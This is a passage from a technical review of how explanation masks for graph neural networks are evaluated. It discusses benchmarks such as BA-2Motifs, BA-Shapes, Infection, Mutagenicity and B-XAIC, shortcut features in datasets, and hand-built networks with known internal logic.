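| GAT | 0.835 | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.818 |
| CAL | 0.776 | 0.791 | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.969 | 0.965 |
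| SMGNN | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| GSAT | 0.907 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.994 |

With GIN, self-denoising improved ROC-AUC in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, though many gains were small. With two other network types, GSAT's masks on BA-2Motifs got very slightly worse. The method needs no retraining and adds only 4–6% to the running time, so it seems well worth trying on a trained model.

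### Multiplying the mask round by round

Cai and colleagues also feed the mask back, but they use each new mask to shrink the previous one. Their self-reflection method starts with a score of 1 for every edge and repeats

Z(t) = F(G ⊙ Z(t−1)) × Z(t−1)

with the multiplication done edge by edge. The extractor's output is never above 1, so an edge's score can only fall or stay the same. If a motif edge gets 0.95 from the extractor in each of three rounds and a background edge gets 0.7, their final scores are 0.86 and 0.34. This removes much more of the background than GSAT's penalty does.

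The order of the edges wouldn't change in this example, so neither would ROC-AUC. Self-reflection can improve the ranking only if the extractor changes its relative scores between rounds, which is the instability that Tai and colleagues use training to remove. Because the final score is a product, it ranks edges in the same order as the average logarithm of their scores from all the rounds. The method therefore resembles averaging over seeds, except that one model scores the same graph several times as its edges get weaker. When Cai and colleagues kept only the newest scores instead of multiplying, accuracy and ROC-AUC stayed flat or gradually fell.

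They also prove that some optimal sequence of masks is the same in every round, assuming that the extractor can produce any sequence of falling masks. For Z to stay constant, the extractor must score every remaining edge 1 in the second round, whatever scores it gave them in the first. Tai and colleagues' version of consistency instead requires the same scores in both rounds. These requirements match only if every score is 0 or 1. The theorem doesn't imply that a consistent mask is good, because a mask that keeps only the base can satisfy the same equation.

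A fine-tuned version of self-reflection adds a penalty for differences between the masks from different rounds. These are the results on Spurious-Motif, with GIN as the network:

| Method | ROC-AUC, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 | Accuracy, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 0.785 | 0.741 | 0.720 | 52.7% | 49.1% | 44.2% |
| Self-reflection | 0.803 | 0.797 | 0.805 | 53.4% | 47.9% | 44.0% |
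| Self-reflection, fine-tuned | 0.844 | 0.840 | 0.801 | 54.1% | 49.2% | 42.5% |

At b = 0.9, self-reflection raises ROC-AUC from about 0.72 to 0.80 without improving accuracy. Part of the gain may come from comparing different training runs. The GSAT scores match those in the original GSAT paper, so Cai and colleagues probably copied them, while their own results average four new runs. They also describe ROC-AUC as "relatively stable" from one round to the next, which is hard to reconcile with an eight-point gain from the extra rounds. Scoring the same trained models before and after self-reflection would show how much of the gain comes from self-reflection itself.

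With PNA at b = 0.9, ROC-AUC falls slightly, from 0.887 to 0.874, and accuracy probably falls by about one point, from 57.0% to 55.7%. The paper reports a larger drop in accuracy because it starts from 61.4%, which is the accuracy Miao and colleagues reported for PNA without a mask. They reported 57.0% for GSAT with PNA.

The penalty for inconsistency doesn't clearly help when the shortcut is strong. At b = 0.9, fine-tuning with GSAT's ordinary loss gave a higher ROC-AUC than fine-tuning with the consistency loss, both with GIN (0.823 against 0.801) and with PNA (0.846 against 0.811). The gap with GIN is about the size of the spread between runs.

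Outside Spurious-Motif, the most striking result is on MolHIV, a set of molecules labelled by whether they inhibit HIV, where the reported score rises from 77.6 to 96.9. Cai and colleagues see this as a sign that their method counters shortcuts, but they call the metric ROC-AUC in one place and accuracy in another. Few of these molecules are active, so a model could reach a very high accuracy by labelling them all inactive.

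### When accuracy and mask quality part ways

Cai and colleagues saw accuracy and ROC-AUC move in opposite directions most clearly with PNA at b = 0.9, where accuracy rose sharply in the fourth round while ROC-AUC dropped. They suggest that the model concentrates on fewer edges. This could help the classifier by removing distractions, but it could also lower ROC-AUC by pushing weaker motif edges below some background edges. In a sample of edges they tracked, the scores of background edges fell quickly, while most motif edges kept high scores and a small fraction fell.

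This is a plausible account of that case, but falling scores affect ROC-AUC only if they change the order of the edges, and the plots of average scores don't show how often that happened. It also doesn't explain why the mask improved with GIN but accuracy didn't. The classifier may be the cause. It learned from first-round masks, so after several rounds of multiplication it receives much weaker messages than it did in training. In experiments with self-denoising, retraining only the classifier on the corrected masks for ten epochs raised accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, which supports this explanation. The classifier may also still be using what remains of the base. Retraining it on the final masks, then scoring graphs with matched and unmatched bases separately, would help distinguish these explanations.

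### Agreeing on the wrong edges

Disagreement between runs limits how accurate their masks can be, even when the true subgraph is unknown. Suppose the true subgraph has six edges and two runs each highlight six edges, only two of which are shared. Each true edge can count once, and the two shared edges can count a second time, so at most eight of the 12 highlights are correct. The masks' mean precision is therefore at most 8/12, or 0.67. If the masks were identical, the limit would be 1, but their precision could still be 0, because all six highlighted edges could be in the base.

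This argument assumes that there is one right subgraph, which is false when a graph has two houses and either one is enough to determine the label. It also concerns only the cause of the label, while the edges a model relies on can differ between seeds. A change in the second pass is even weaker evidence, because the classifier made its original prediction from the first mask, and the extractor's output may change only because the graph is unlike those it was trained on.

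Agreement between runs is least informative when the training data contain a strong shortcut, because every seed trains on the same shortcut. If the classifier learns to rely on the base, training would tend to give base edges high scores in every run, and averaging the masks would preserve those scores. The extractor could also score those edges highly again when given the masked graph, so self-denoising would not remove them. A stable mask can even be unrelated to how the model infers the label, a failure that Azzolin and colleagues found in many interpretable models.

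The finding that unstable edges are mostly unimportant comes from BA-2Motifs and the molecule datasets, none of which has a planted shortcut. It may not hold for data where a shortcut leads the model to favour the wrong edges. A direct test on Spurious-Motif would measure, for each seed, how much of the mask's weight falls on the base and how much those edges change in the second pass. Base edges that score high in every run and barely change would be a shortcut that neither stability check can detect.

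## House motifs and infection paths: when the model does not use the planted structure

A model can also bypass the true subgraph even without a planted shortcut. BA-Shapes and BA-2Motifs, two long-standing benchmarks for edge masks, treat a planted house or ring as the right explanation, but a network can label their data correctly using much less than the full motif. A mask that misses part of the house may therefore still faithfully show what the network uses.

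### Twenty-five edges or twenty-six

BA-Shapes is the graph with 80 planted houses on which Himmelhuber and colleagues scored GNNExplainer. It has a Barabási–Albert base of 300 nodes and some random extra edges, and the network labels each node as the top of a house, a shoulder, a bottom corner or part of the base. BA-2Motifs has 1,000 separate graphs of 25 nodes each, and the network classifies each graph by whether it contains a house or a ring. All nodes have identical features, so only the pattern of edges can reveal the label. Cai and colleagues still use BA-2Motifs to test whether a model focuses on the causal part of a graph, and they expect a good method to highlight the motif whatever the base looks like.

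Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found that the average number of neighbours per node separates the two classes perfectly. It is 2 in every graph with a ring and 2.08 in every graph with a house. Each graph has 25 nodes, so those averages correspond to 25 and 26 edges. The difference arises because a house has one more edge than a ring, while the rest of the graph always has 20. A network that counts edges can therefore reach 100% accuracy without locating the motif.

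Looking for a triangle would work too. If one edge joins the motif to the base, the base has 20 nodes and 19 edges, which makes it a tree. Trees contain no cycles, so any triangle must belong to a house.

Fontanesi and colleagues trained three kinds of network on BA-2Motifs, and all three classified every graph correctly. They then scored the nodes with two post-hoc methods, integrated gradients (IG) and class activation mapping (CAM), and used ROC-AUC to measure how well the scores matched each of two possible answers. The first was the planted motif, and the second was the set of nodes with more than three neighbours, which raise the average degree and lie mostly in the base.

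| Network | Motif, IG | Motif, CAM | High-degree nodes, IG | High-degree nodes, CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph echo state network | 0.776 | 0.769 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.412 | 0.812 |
| GraphConv | 0.893 | 0.843 | 0.958 | 0.965 |

The echo state network, whose message-passing weights stay at their initial values, seems to use the number of neighbours. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the other two networks learned the motif. This is convincing for GIN, but GraphConv's scores on this dataset are closer to the high-degree nodes than to the motif with both methods. The high-degree nodes are only an approximate answer, since a network that counts edges depends on all of them equally. A more direct test would add an edge to the base of a graph with a ring and check whether the prediction changes to "house".

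### Five reasons a good mask can score badly, or a bad one well

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) describe five problems with comparing explanations to a planted answer. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review of explanation methods, summarizes these problems.

A network may predict "ring" by default, using a constant term (a bias) that favours "ring" in every graph, and switch only if it detects evidence of a house. The ring's edges then contribute nothing to the prediction, so a faithful mask need not highlight them. If the masks were perfect on houses and random on rings, and the classes were equally common, the average ROC-AUC would be 0.75.

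Evidence may also be redundant. If a triangle is enough to identify a house, a faithful mask could highlight only the triangle's three edges, giving perfect precision but a recall of 0.5.

In other cases, a method can find the planted answer without examining the network. When the task is to label a node in a house, the rest of the house is close by, so a method that favours nearby edges will do well. One such method is personalized PageRank, which scores nodes by how often a random walker visits them if the walker keeps returning to the target node. In *GraphFramEx*, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) found that it did best on the usual synthetic benchmarks. PageRank gives the same scores whatever network is being explained, so its success is not evidence of faithfulness, and neither is a similar score from a more elaborate explainer.

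Conversely, if a weak network hasn't learned the task, its mask may miss the motif because the network doesn't use it, and the explainer gets blamed for the network's failure.

Finally, the architecture may prevent the network from using only the planted structure. A graph convolutional network, for example, scales each message by the number of neighbours at both ends of the edge. The edge that joins a house to the base therefore changes the strength of the messages inside the house, and a faithful mask might reasonably include it. Too few rounds of message passing can also keep the network from using the whole house. The top of a house is two steps from the bottom corners, so a network with one round can't use the edge between those corners to label the top.

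### Parts of the house

Himmelhuber and colleagues tested for redundant evidence in BA-Shapes by giving a three-layer graph convolutional network only part of the graph around a node. They measured the entropy of its predicted class probabilities, which is lower when the prediction is more certain.

| Input | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
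| Everything within reach of the network | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| The target node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The house does not have the lowest entropy by a clear margin in every column, as it should if it were the best explanation. For top nodes, its entropy is barely lower than that of the target node alone, and for shoulder nodes, the larger neighbourhood has slightly lower entropy. Himmelhuber and colleagues also tested smaller pieces of the house on left shoulder nodes. The triangle and the square each led to the correct label in nearly all cases, with entropy about as low as that of the whole house.

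This is good evidence that the network doesn't need all six edges. The entropies are harder to interpret, because low entropy means only that the network is confident, and a small fragment is unlike anything in its training data. The network is fairly uncertain even with its full input. Guessing evenly among four classes gives an entropy of 1.39 nats or 2 bits, compared with 1.31 for top nodes.

They suggest trying several candidate motifs around each node and treating the one with the best combination of entropy and accuracy as the true explanation. The chosen motif is more faithful to the network, but it no longer shows what determines the label in the data. Two networks could also have different "true" explanations for the same node, so their scores would not be comparable.

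The same study shows that the edges an explainer selects may not even be enough to reproduce the network's prediction. When Himmelhuber and colleagues kept only the six edges that GNNExplainer scored highest, the predicted class changed for 66% of top nodes and 19% of nodes across the dataset.

### Infection, community and saturation

Faber and colleagues responded with three benchmarks in which the network should need the known evidence. In the infection benchmark, some nodes of a random graph are infected, and the network predicts how many steps separate each uninfected node from the nearest infected one. The annotated explanation is the path between the two nodes. Evaluators use only nodes with a single shortest path, so no other path would serve equally well.

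If the infection path has three edges, it is the only route by which a signal from an infected node can reach the target within three rounds of message passing, and removing any of its edges would change the correct label. A model can't easily use "three steps" as its default answer, because nodes with no infected node in range already form their own class. Picking nearby edges doesn't work well because most of them lead away from the path. In the version used in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025), each node has about four incoming edges, and only one is on the path.

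The annotation still leaves out the healthy nodes nearby. They are also evidence, because a node is three steps from infection only if no node one or two steps away is infected.

The results of He and colleagues suggest that a network does use the path. They trained a four-layer network that classified every node in the test graph correctly, then searched for the sequence of messages that contributed most to each prediction. That sequence matched the true path exactly in 99.07% of cases. An approximate search from *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023) matched it in 91.12%. A mask that misses the path in this network is therefore probably a bad mask.

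The community benchmark is about groups of densely connected nodes, so the evidence is likely to be spread over many edges instead of one path. The saturation benchmark tests negative evidence, which is evidence against the predicted class. In the version that He and colleagues used, each graph has 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest are gray. The network predicts whether a node has more red or blue neighbours. It has only one layer, so it can't use distant nodes, and no bias terms, so it can't favour a class by default. For a node labelled "red", edges to red neighbours support the answer, edges to blue neighbours count against it, and edges to gray neighbours are irrelevant.

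Faber and colleagues tested GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, which were designed for graphs, and several gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, the two graph-specific methods did poorly, the gradient-based methods had mixed results, and no method did well on all three benchmarks.

### ShapeGGen

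*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) introduced ShapeGGen, a generator meant to avoid these pitfalls and produce more varied data. The standard version starts with 1,200 houses and grows each one to about 11 nodes by adding nodes that attach preferentially to well-connected ones. It then links these pieces so that every node has one or two houses in its immediate neighbourhood, and this number determines the node's label. A house counts if at least one of its nodes is a neighbour of the node being labelled. Each node also has 11 features, four of which correlate with the label.

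Agarwal and colleagues write that ShapeGGen ensures its explanations are not redundant or trivially correct, and that weak networks are not a problem. ShapeGGen's definitions don't fully support this. Every node has at least one house nearby, so a network can predict "one" by default and only has to detect a second. The label rule also allows a network to detect a house by its triangle. The four informative features could let it predict some labels without using any edges, which would leave little for an edge mask to explain.

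The annotation also seems too broad. It marks every house within the network's range (three steps in the standard version), but the label depends only on houses that touch the immediate neighbourhood. A mask can therefore lose points for leaving out a house that has no effect on the label.

ShapeGGen is still useful for varying one property at a time. SubgraphX, which searches for important subgraphs, was the best explainer on average, but no method did well on every property. The paper's unfaithfulness score was about 60% lower for triangle motifs than for house motifs. This could mean that explainers struggle with larger motifs, but the networks may also rely on only part of the house.

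### One score from several layers of attention

A graph attention network (GAT) computes a weight for each edge in every layer, and often several per layer, one for each attention head. Within each head, the weights on the messages entering a node, including the node's message to itself, add up to 1. To get a single edge mask, researchers have usually averaged each edge's weights over the layers and heads.

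In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the average ignores how messages reach the node being labelled. Their method, GAtt, follows the computation tree. The node being labelled is the root, the nodes that send it messages in the last layer are one level down, and the nodes that send messages to those are a level below. An edge can appear in the tree several times, so GAtt multiplies its attention weight at each appearance by the weights on the rest of the path to the root, then adds up these products.

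In their example, a two-layer network labels node 27, and the edge from node 40 to node 27 appears twice. In the last layer its weight is 0.25. In the first layer its weight is 0.9, but that message then has to pass through node 27's connection to itself, which has a weight of 0.25 in the last layer. The score is

0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475

The average would be 0.575. Suppose an edge into node 40 has a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Its average is 0.9, so it ranks above the edge from node 40 to node 27. But its last-layer message reaches node 40 too late to affect node 27, and its first-layer message must then cross an edge with a weight of 0.25, so its GAtt score is 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23.

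Shin and colleagues compared these masks with the planted answers, using three-layer networks with one attention head. GATv2 is a variant of GAT with a more flexible formula for attention. FastDnX is a post-hoc method that explains a simpler network trained to imitate the original. All columns except accuracy report ROC-AUC scores.

| Data and network | Accuracy | Averaged attention | GAtt | GNNExplainer | FastDnX |
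|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes, GAT | 95.7% | 0.798 | 0.959 | 0.892 | 0.992 |
| BA-Shapes, GATv2 | 97.1% | 0.788 | 0.962 | 0.932 | 0.992 |
| Infection, GAT | 92.7% | 0.879 | 0.998 | 0.927 | 0.657 |
| Infection, GATv2 | 99.9% | 0.472 | 0.863 | 0.761 | 0.506 |

GAtt beats averaging every time, so a poor result for averaged attention doesn't show that the attention weights are uninformative. The Infection results are more convincing than those on BA-Shapes, because GAtt favours edges near the target, and on BA-Shapes that helps even without a network. The networks on BA-Shapes also received each node's number of neighbours as a feature, so they could use it without any messages. Shin and colleagues noticed that GAtt emphasized the nearest edges within a house, and they connect this to the pitfalls Faber and colleagues describe. Running GAtt with equal attention weights would show how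 much of its score comes from the computation tree alone.

FastDnX is best on BA-Shapes but close to chance on Infection with GATv2, so someone who tested only on BA-Shapes would get the ranking badly wrong.

GATv2 is almost perfectly accurate on Infection, but its masks are worse than those of the less accurate GAT. This may be because attention only sets each message's weight. Later layers can still ignore a message with a high weight or respond strongly to one with a low weight.

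Tests on real data show a similar difference. On Cora, a citation network, Shin and colleagues reduced the attention on one edge at a time and recorded how much the model's confidence fell. With a two-layer GAT, the correlation between this drop and the edge's score was 0.85 for GAtt and 0.18 for averaging. With GATv2, it was 0.10 for GAtt and 0.01 for averaging.

### What GNNExplainer does with evidence against the answer

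GNNExplainer has its own problem with combining evidence. It adjusts its mask by following each edge's gradient, which is the rate at which the network's output changes as the edge's weight changes. It raises an edge's score when increasing the edge's weight would support the prediction, and lowers the score otherwise. He et al. prove that, without the extra penalties, if the gradient keeps the same sign at every weight from 0 to 1, the best score for that edge is 1 when the sign is positive and 0 when it is negative, regardless of the gradient's size.

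If a network relies heavily on the roof of a planted house motif and only slightly on the floor, GNNExplainer could score the edges in both near 1. The mask would then match the whole house better than the network's actual reliance on its edges does.

In the red-and-blue task, GNNExplainer kept the edges to red neighbours when the prediction was "red" and gave edges to blue neighbours a score of 0. Edges to gray neighbours have gradients near zero, but the penalty on mask size pushed their scores to 0 as well. Readers therefore can't tell from the mask which edges are evidence against the answer and which are irrelevant. The mask was almost identical to one that marks edges with clearly positive gradients, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means the masks are proportional).

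The proof also suggests a fix. He and colleagues ran GNNExplainer again with "blue" as the target, and it kept the blue edges. Subtracting the second mask from the first gives red edges positive scores, blue edges negative scores and gray edges scores near zero. The resulting scores had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients.

The fix is less straightforward with more classes. When He and colleagues added green nodes and a green class, the gradients for a "red" prediction no longer marked other colours as negative evidence. A network with a separate output for each class can raise its score for "blue" without lowering its score for "red".

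The assumption about signs also fails in many networks. On real datasets, few gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. On Infection, GNNExplainer's similarity to the positive-gradient mask was 0.85. The theory therefore explains the red-and-blue result very well but is less reliable for graph classification tasks like BA-2Motifs.

### Controls for each pitfall

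To detect a default class, evaluators can score the masks separately for each class. They can also add a class with no motif. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025) uses the BA-Neg dataset, in which a graph contains a house, a ring, both or neither. If the network treats "neither" as the default, it still needs evidence of a house to distinguish "house" from "neither", and it has to check for a ring to distinguish "house" from "both".

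When part of a motif is enough to identify the class, a benchmark also needs near misses, graphs in which the motif is almost complete. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) removes one edge from the motif in a third of the BA-2Motifs graphs and gives those graphs their own label, so a triangle alone no longer proves that the house is complete. But a network can still classify most of the graphs by counting edges. Graphs with a complete house have 26 edges, those with a broken ring have 24, and those with a complete ring or a broken house have 25. If half the broken motifs are houses and half are rings, a network that only counts edges can label five graphs in six correctly, so an accuracy of 83% would be no evidence that it recognizes motifs.

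Choosing more distinct motifs doesn't solve this. The house and the three-by-three grid in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) both contain squares, although they were paired because they supposedly share no structure, and the grid has twice as many edges. A better approach is to vary the base until simple counts overlap between classes. In one of Fontanesi and colleagues' datasets, the label depends on whether a house is green or blue, and the average number of neighbours has the same range in both classes. Integrated gradients and CAM matched the houses with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.947 for all three networks. Those were node scores, however, so the networks may have used the colours without the edges.

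When several explanations are valid, Agarwal and colleagues compare the mask with each one and keep the best match. This works if the evaluator can list them all. Retraining the model without the true edges can reveal whether something missing from the list still predicts the label.

Testing for trivial explanations requires a baseline that ignores the GNN, such as personalized PageRank or distance from the target. A random mask is too easy to beat on BA-Shapes.

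A weak network's accuracy should be compared with the best achievable accuracy, which may be well below 100%. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* simulates a disease that spreads partly by chance and has a network predict who will catch it. The network's accuracy was 82.5%, close to the 83.1% of an ideal predictor, so it had little left to learn.

The architecture should have enough layers to reach the evidence. Shin and colleagues' version of Infection meets this requirement by putting all nodes beyond the network's range into one class. Testing several architectures, as Fontanesi and colleagues recommend, can show whether a low score comes from the explainer or from the rule that one network learned. A researcher can also set the network's weights by hand to be sure which rule it uses.

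## Molecules: assumed functional groups and models with hand-set rules

Setting a network's weights by hand is still rare. Most tests on molecules use a trained network and assume which functional group is the correct explanation. In the mutagenicity data, the assumed explanation is the nitro group or the amino group (one nitrogen and two hydrogens).

### Where the mutagenicity answer comes from

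The mutagenicity labels come from laboratory tests that expose bacteria to a compound and count the mutations. Each test gives one result for the whole molecule and doesn't identify the atoms responsible. Benchmark designers choose those atoms using general chemical knowledge. Many compounds with nitro or amino groups are mutagenic, so the designers mark these groups as the correct explanation wherever they occur in a mutagenic molecule.

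Papers use the name Mutag for two collections. The smaller contains about 200 aromatic nitro compounds that Debnath and colleagues studied in 1991. Molecules of both classes contain a nitro group, so its presence can't separate the classes. Debnath and colleagues related mutagenicity to hydrophobicity and to the energies of molecular orbitals, both of which depend on much more of the molecule than one group.

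The larger collection, usually called Mutagenicity, has more than 4,300 molecules and comes from Kazius, McGuire and Bursi (2005). It is more varied, so the two groups are more informative about the label, but the assumed answer is still incomplete. Some compounds are mutagenic without either group, and amino acids contain amino groups without being mutagenic. An amino group is more likely to make a compound mutagenic when it is attached to an aromatic ring, so the ring may be part of the cause. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, conclude that nobody can assign the true explanation with certainty when labels come from experiments like these.

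ROC-AUC requires at least one true edge, so evaluators usually score masks only on mutagenic molecules that contain one of the groups. The classifier still has to label the non-mutagenic molecules, but a method can highlight an arbitrary fragment of each one without lowering its ROC-AUC. Some versions of the data also leave out mutagenic molecules that have neither group, which makes the assumed answer fit the labels better. GSAT's ROC-AUC of 0.996 on Mutag is good evidence that its masks find the annotated groups, but much weaker evidence that they find the cause of mutagenicity.

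### When the mask highlights a carbon ring

Suppose a mask highlights a carbon ring instead of the nitro group attached to it. The network may have learned a shortcut because rings are common among the mutagenic training molecules, in which case the mask is faithful and the error is in the network. Or the network may use the nitro group, and the explainer is wrong. *OrphicX* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2022) points out this ambiguity for any explanation that looks irrelevant. With mutagenicity, a third possibility is that the ring does contribute to the label.

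Researchers often resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the chemistry is right. In an example from *CastX*, removing a carbon–carbon bond from one molecule has an estimated effect of 0.35 on the network's prediction, but the average effect over a group of similar graphs is 0.03 (p = 0.5). Yu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the bond is spurious and that the molecule's two nitro groups explain the network's prediction.

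The average over similar graphs doesn't show whether a bond matters in a single molecule, which is what a user wants to know. If the network responds to the bond in that molecule, a faithful mask should include it, even if the bond rarely matters in similar graphs. A p-value of 0.5 also means only that the test failed to detect an effect. The network may well use the nitro groups, but their agreement with chemical knowledge doesn't establish that it does.

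### Labels computed from the structure

B-XAIC removes the uncertainty about what determines the label by using a program to compute labels from each molecule's structure. Its 50,000 molecules come from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds. Three tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus and halogens, and a fourth is to detect indole, a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring with one nitrogen. The PAINS task covers 480 patterns that chemists associate with false positives in drug screening. The last two tasks are to determine whether a molecule has more than four rings and whether it has a ring of more than six atoms.

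For a molecule that contains the relevant pattern, Proszewska and colleagues compute ROC-AUC against the known atoms or bonds. If the pattern is absent, no atom or bond should stand out, so they test whether the scores are even. They take the first and third quartiles of the scores, Q1 and Q3, and count a score as an outlier if it lies outside the range

Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

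The mask passes if there are no outliers. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect the result, so we can compare methods with different scales.

This test is a useful addition to ROC-AUC, but a mask with no outliers is not necessarily even. If four bonds in a 20-bond molecule score 1 and the others score 0, both quartiles are 0, so the 1s are outliers and the mask fails. If six score 1, the third quartile rises to 1, the allowed range becomes −1.5 to 2.5, and the mask passes although it highlights a larger fragment. The test can also fail a nearly even mask, such as one in which 19 bonds score 0.500 and one scores 0.501.

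The table shows results for bonds, averaged over tasks, with GIN as the trained network. FlowX traces contributions along the paths that messages take. Integrated Gradients, used earlier to score nodes in BA-2Motifs, adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature as the input grows from zero to its actual value. The last row is calculated for a mask that gives every bond the same score.

| Method | ROC-AUC, pattern present | Share passing, pattern absent |
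|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| FlowX | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| GNNExplainer | about 0.60 | 0.56 |
| GraphMask | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Same score everywhere | 0.50 | 1.00 |

PGExplainer ranks the true bonds best, but it almost always highlights some bonds even when there is nothing to find. A benchmark that scored only positive molecules, as mutagenicity studies usually do, would not detect this. The two columns shouldn't be averaged, because the constant mask would average 0.75, while the best average among the real methods is 0.59 for bonds.

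Atom scores were better. Integrated Gradients reached a ROC-AUC of 0.85, and PGMExplainer reached 0.76 and passed the evenness test on 98% of molecules without the pattern. But good atom scores don't guarantee good bond scores. With Deconvolution, a gradient-based method, 79% of atom masks passed the evenness test but only 38% of bond masks did.

### Why a trained network leaves the question open

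Even when the labelling rule is known, the network may have learned a different one. Proszewska and colleagues tested for this by replacing the annotated atoms with carbon and checking whether the network still detected the pattern. F1 fell from over 99% to below 1% for boron, phosphorus and halogens, and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole. For PAINS it fell only from 94.0% to 39.6%, so the network may also have used other evidence there.

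The boron result is convincing because the replacement changes only one atom of indole, which has eight carbons and one nitrogen. The drop shows that the network depends on the nitrogen, but a network that used only the nitrogen and part of the ring system would probably fail in the same way. A faithful mask for that network would miss some of the annotated bonds.

The network also recognized boron, phosphorus, halogens and indole in artificial molecules made from random combinations of atoms, with scores of 98% or more. This is good evidence that the network doesn't depend on the usual surroundings of these patterns, but weaker evidence that it uses the whole pattern, because random molecules may contain few near misses, such as an indole with one bond missing.

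Weighted F1 is a poor guide to how well GIN learned the large-ring task. GIN scores 93.0%, but a model that always answered "no" would score about 91.6%, because only 5.7% of molecules have a large ring. GIN's F1 averaged equally over the two classes is 70.0%, so a bad mask on this task could easily come from the network.

Scoring only the molecules that the network classified correctly changed most results for atoms by no more than 0.06, so wrong answers are not the main problem. But a network can also classify a molecule correctly using features other than the intended pattern, and Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee theirs uses only that pattern.

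Uneven scores on a negative molecule are ambiguous too. A benzene ring without the rest of an indole might raise the network's "indole" score but leave it below the threshold. A faithful mask could then fail the test by highlighting the benzene ring.

### Benchmarks that are true to the model

Building the network by hand removes doubt about what it learned. Monti, Bajardi and colleagues (2024), in *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers*, built three types of node classifier with known internal logic. They proved that the features able to change a classification are exactly the ones they had designated as important. They used the classifiers to test explainers on synthetic and real data, and found that easily overlooked technical details often changed the explainers' behaviour in counterintuitive ways. Their benchmark concerns node features, though, and doesn't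 test edge masks.

*A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, 2025) extended the idea to edges. Its network imitates label propagation, a procedure in which each node adopts the majority label of its neighbours. Some nodes start with a known label, such as red or blue, and the network runs two rounds of voting to classify the others.

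Suppose that after the first round, a target node has three red neighbours and one blue one. The network subtracts the votes and gets a margin of 2 for red. Removing one red edge leaves a margin of 1, so the prediction is still red, but removing two gives a tie. Any two of the three red edges are therefore a minimal set whose removal undoes the prediction. Nerini and colleagues count an edge as important if it belongs to at least one such set, so all three red edges are important and the blue edge isn't. Edges further out are also important if they carry a red vote to a neighbour that then votes red.

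This definition handles redundant edges sensibly. No single red edge is necessary here, so a test that removed one edge at a time would find no important edges. The definition also makes the correct mask depend on the network's behaviour, whether or not red is the node's true label.

The study tested four explainers on citation networks, in which nodes are papers and edges are citations, and scored 100 nodes in each network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the layers to divide the output among the inputs. The figures are mean PR-AUC.

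| Method | Cora | PubMed | OGBN-ArXiv | OGBN-ArXiv, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.958 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.921 | 0.969 |
| Deconvolution | 0.913 | 0.953 | 0.657 | 0.962 |
| LRP | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.992 |

These scores are much higher than those on B-XAIC. But papers tend to cite others on the same topic, so many edges near a target probably carry votes for its predicted class, which would also make the random baseline high.

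The last column shows results after correcting a recurring mistake. The explainers often gave a high score to an edge leading into a neighbour but a low score to the next edge, from that neighbour to the target. A vote that doesn't reach the target can't affect the result, so Nerini and colleagues lower the earlier edge's score. This raises Deconvolution from 0.657 to 0.962 on OGBN-ArXiv. The correction seems worth trying on trained networks, although it will spread any error in the final edge's score to the edges before it.

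They also found that LRP and Deconvolution gave scores extremely close to zero on dense graphs. Multiplying the network's weights by a constant below 1 made the masks considerably better without changing any classification. The important edges also stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from how the size of the weights affected the explainers.

### A network built like a circuit

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, combined hand-set rules with real molecules. They built 14 networks that each detect one chemical pattern, or motif. Each atom is described by its element and number of attached hydrogens, and each bond by its type. Each of these features is encoded as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

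The message from atom u to atom v is a product of three terms:

m(u→v) = ReLU(sender match) × ReLU(receiver match) × ReLU(bond match)

Each match is a weighted sum of features, with weights that the designers chose. If the sender, the receiver or the bond is of the wrong kind, its term is zero and no message passes. An atom then adds up its messages, adds a constant and applies ReLU again. The constant makes counting possible. To detect a nitrogen with at least four carbon neighbours, the network gives each carbon's message a value of 1 and adds −3, so the result is positive only if there are at least four.

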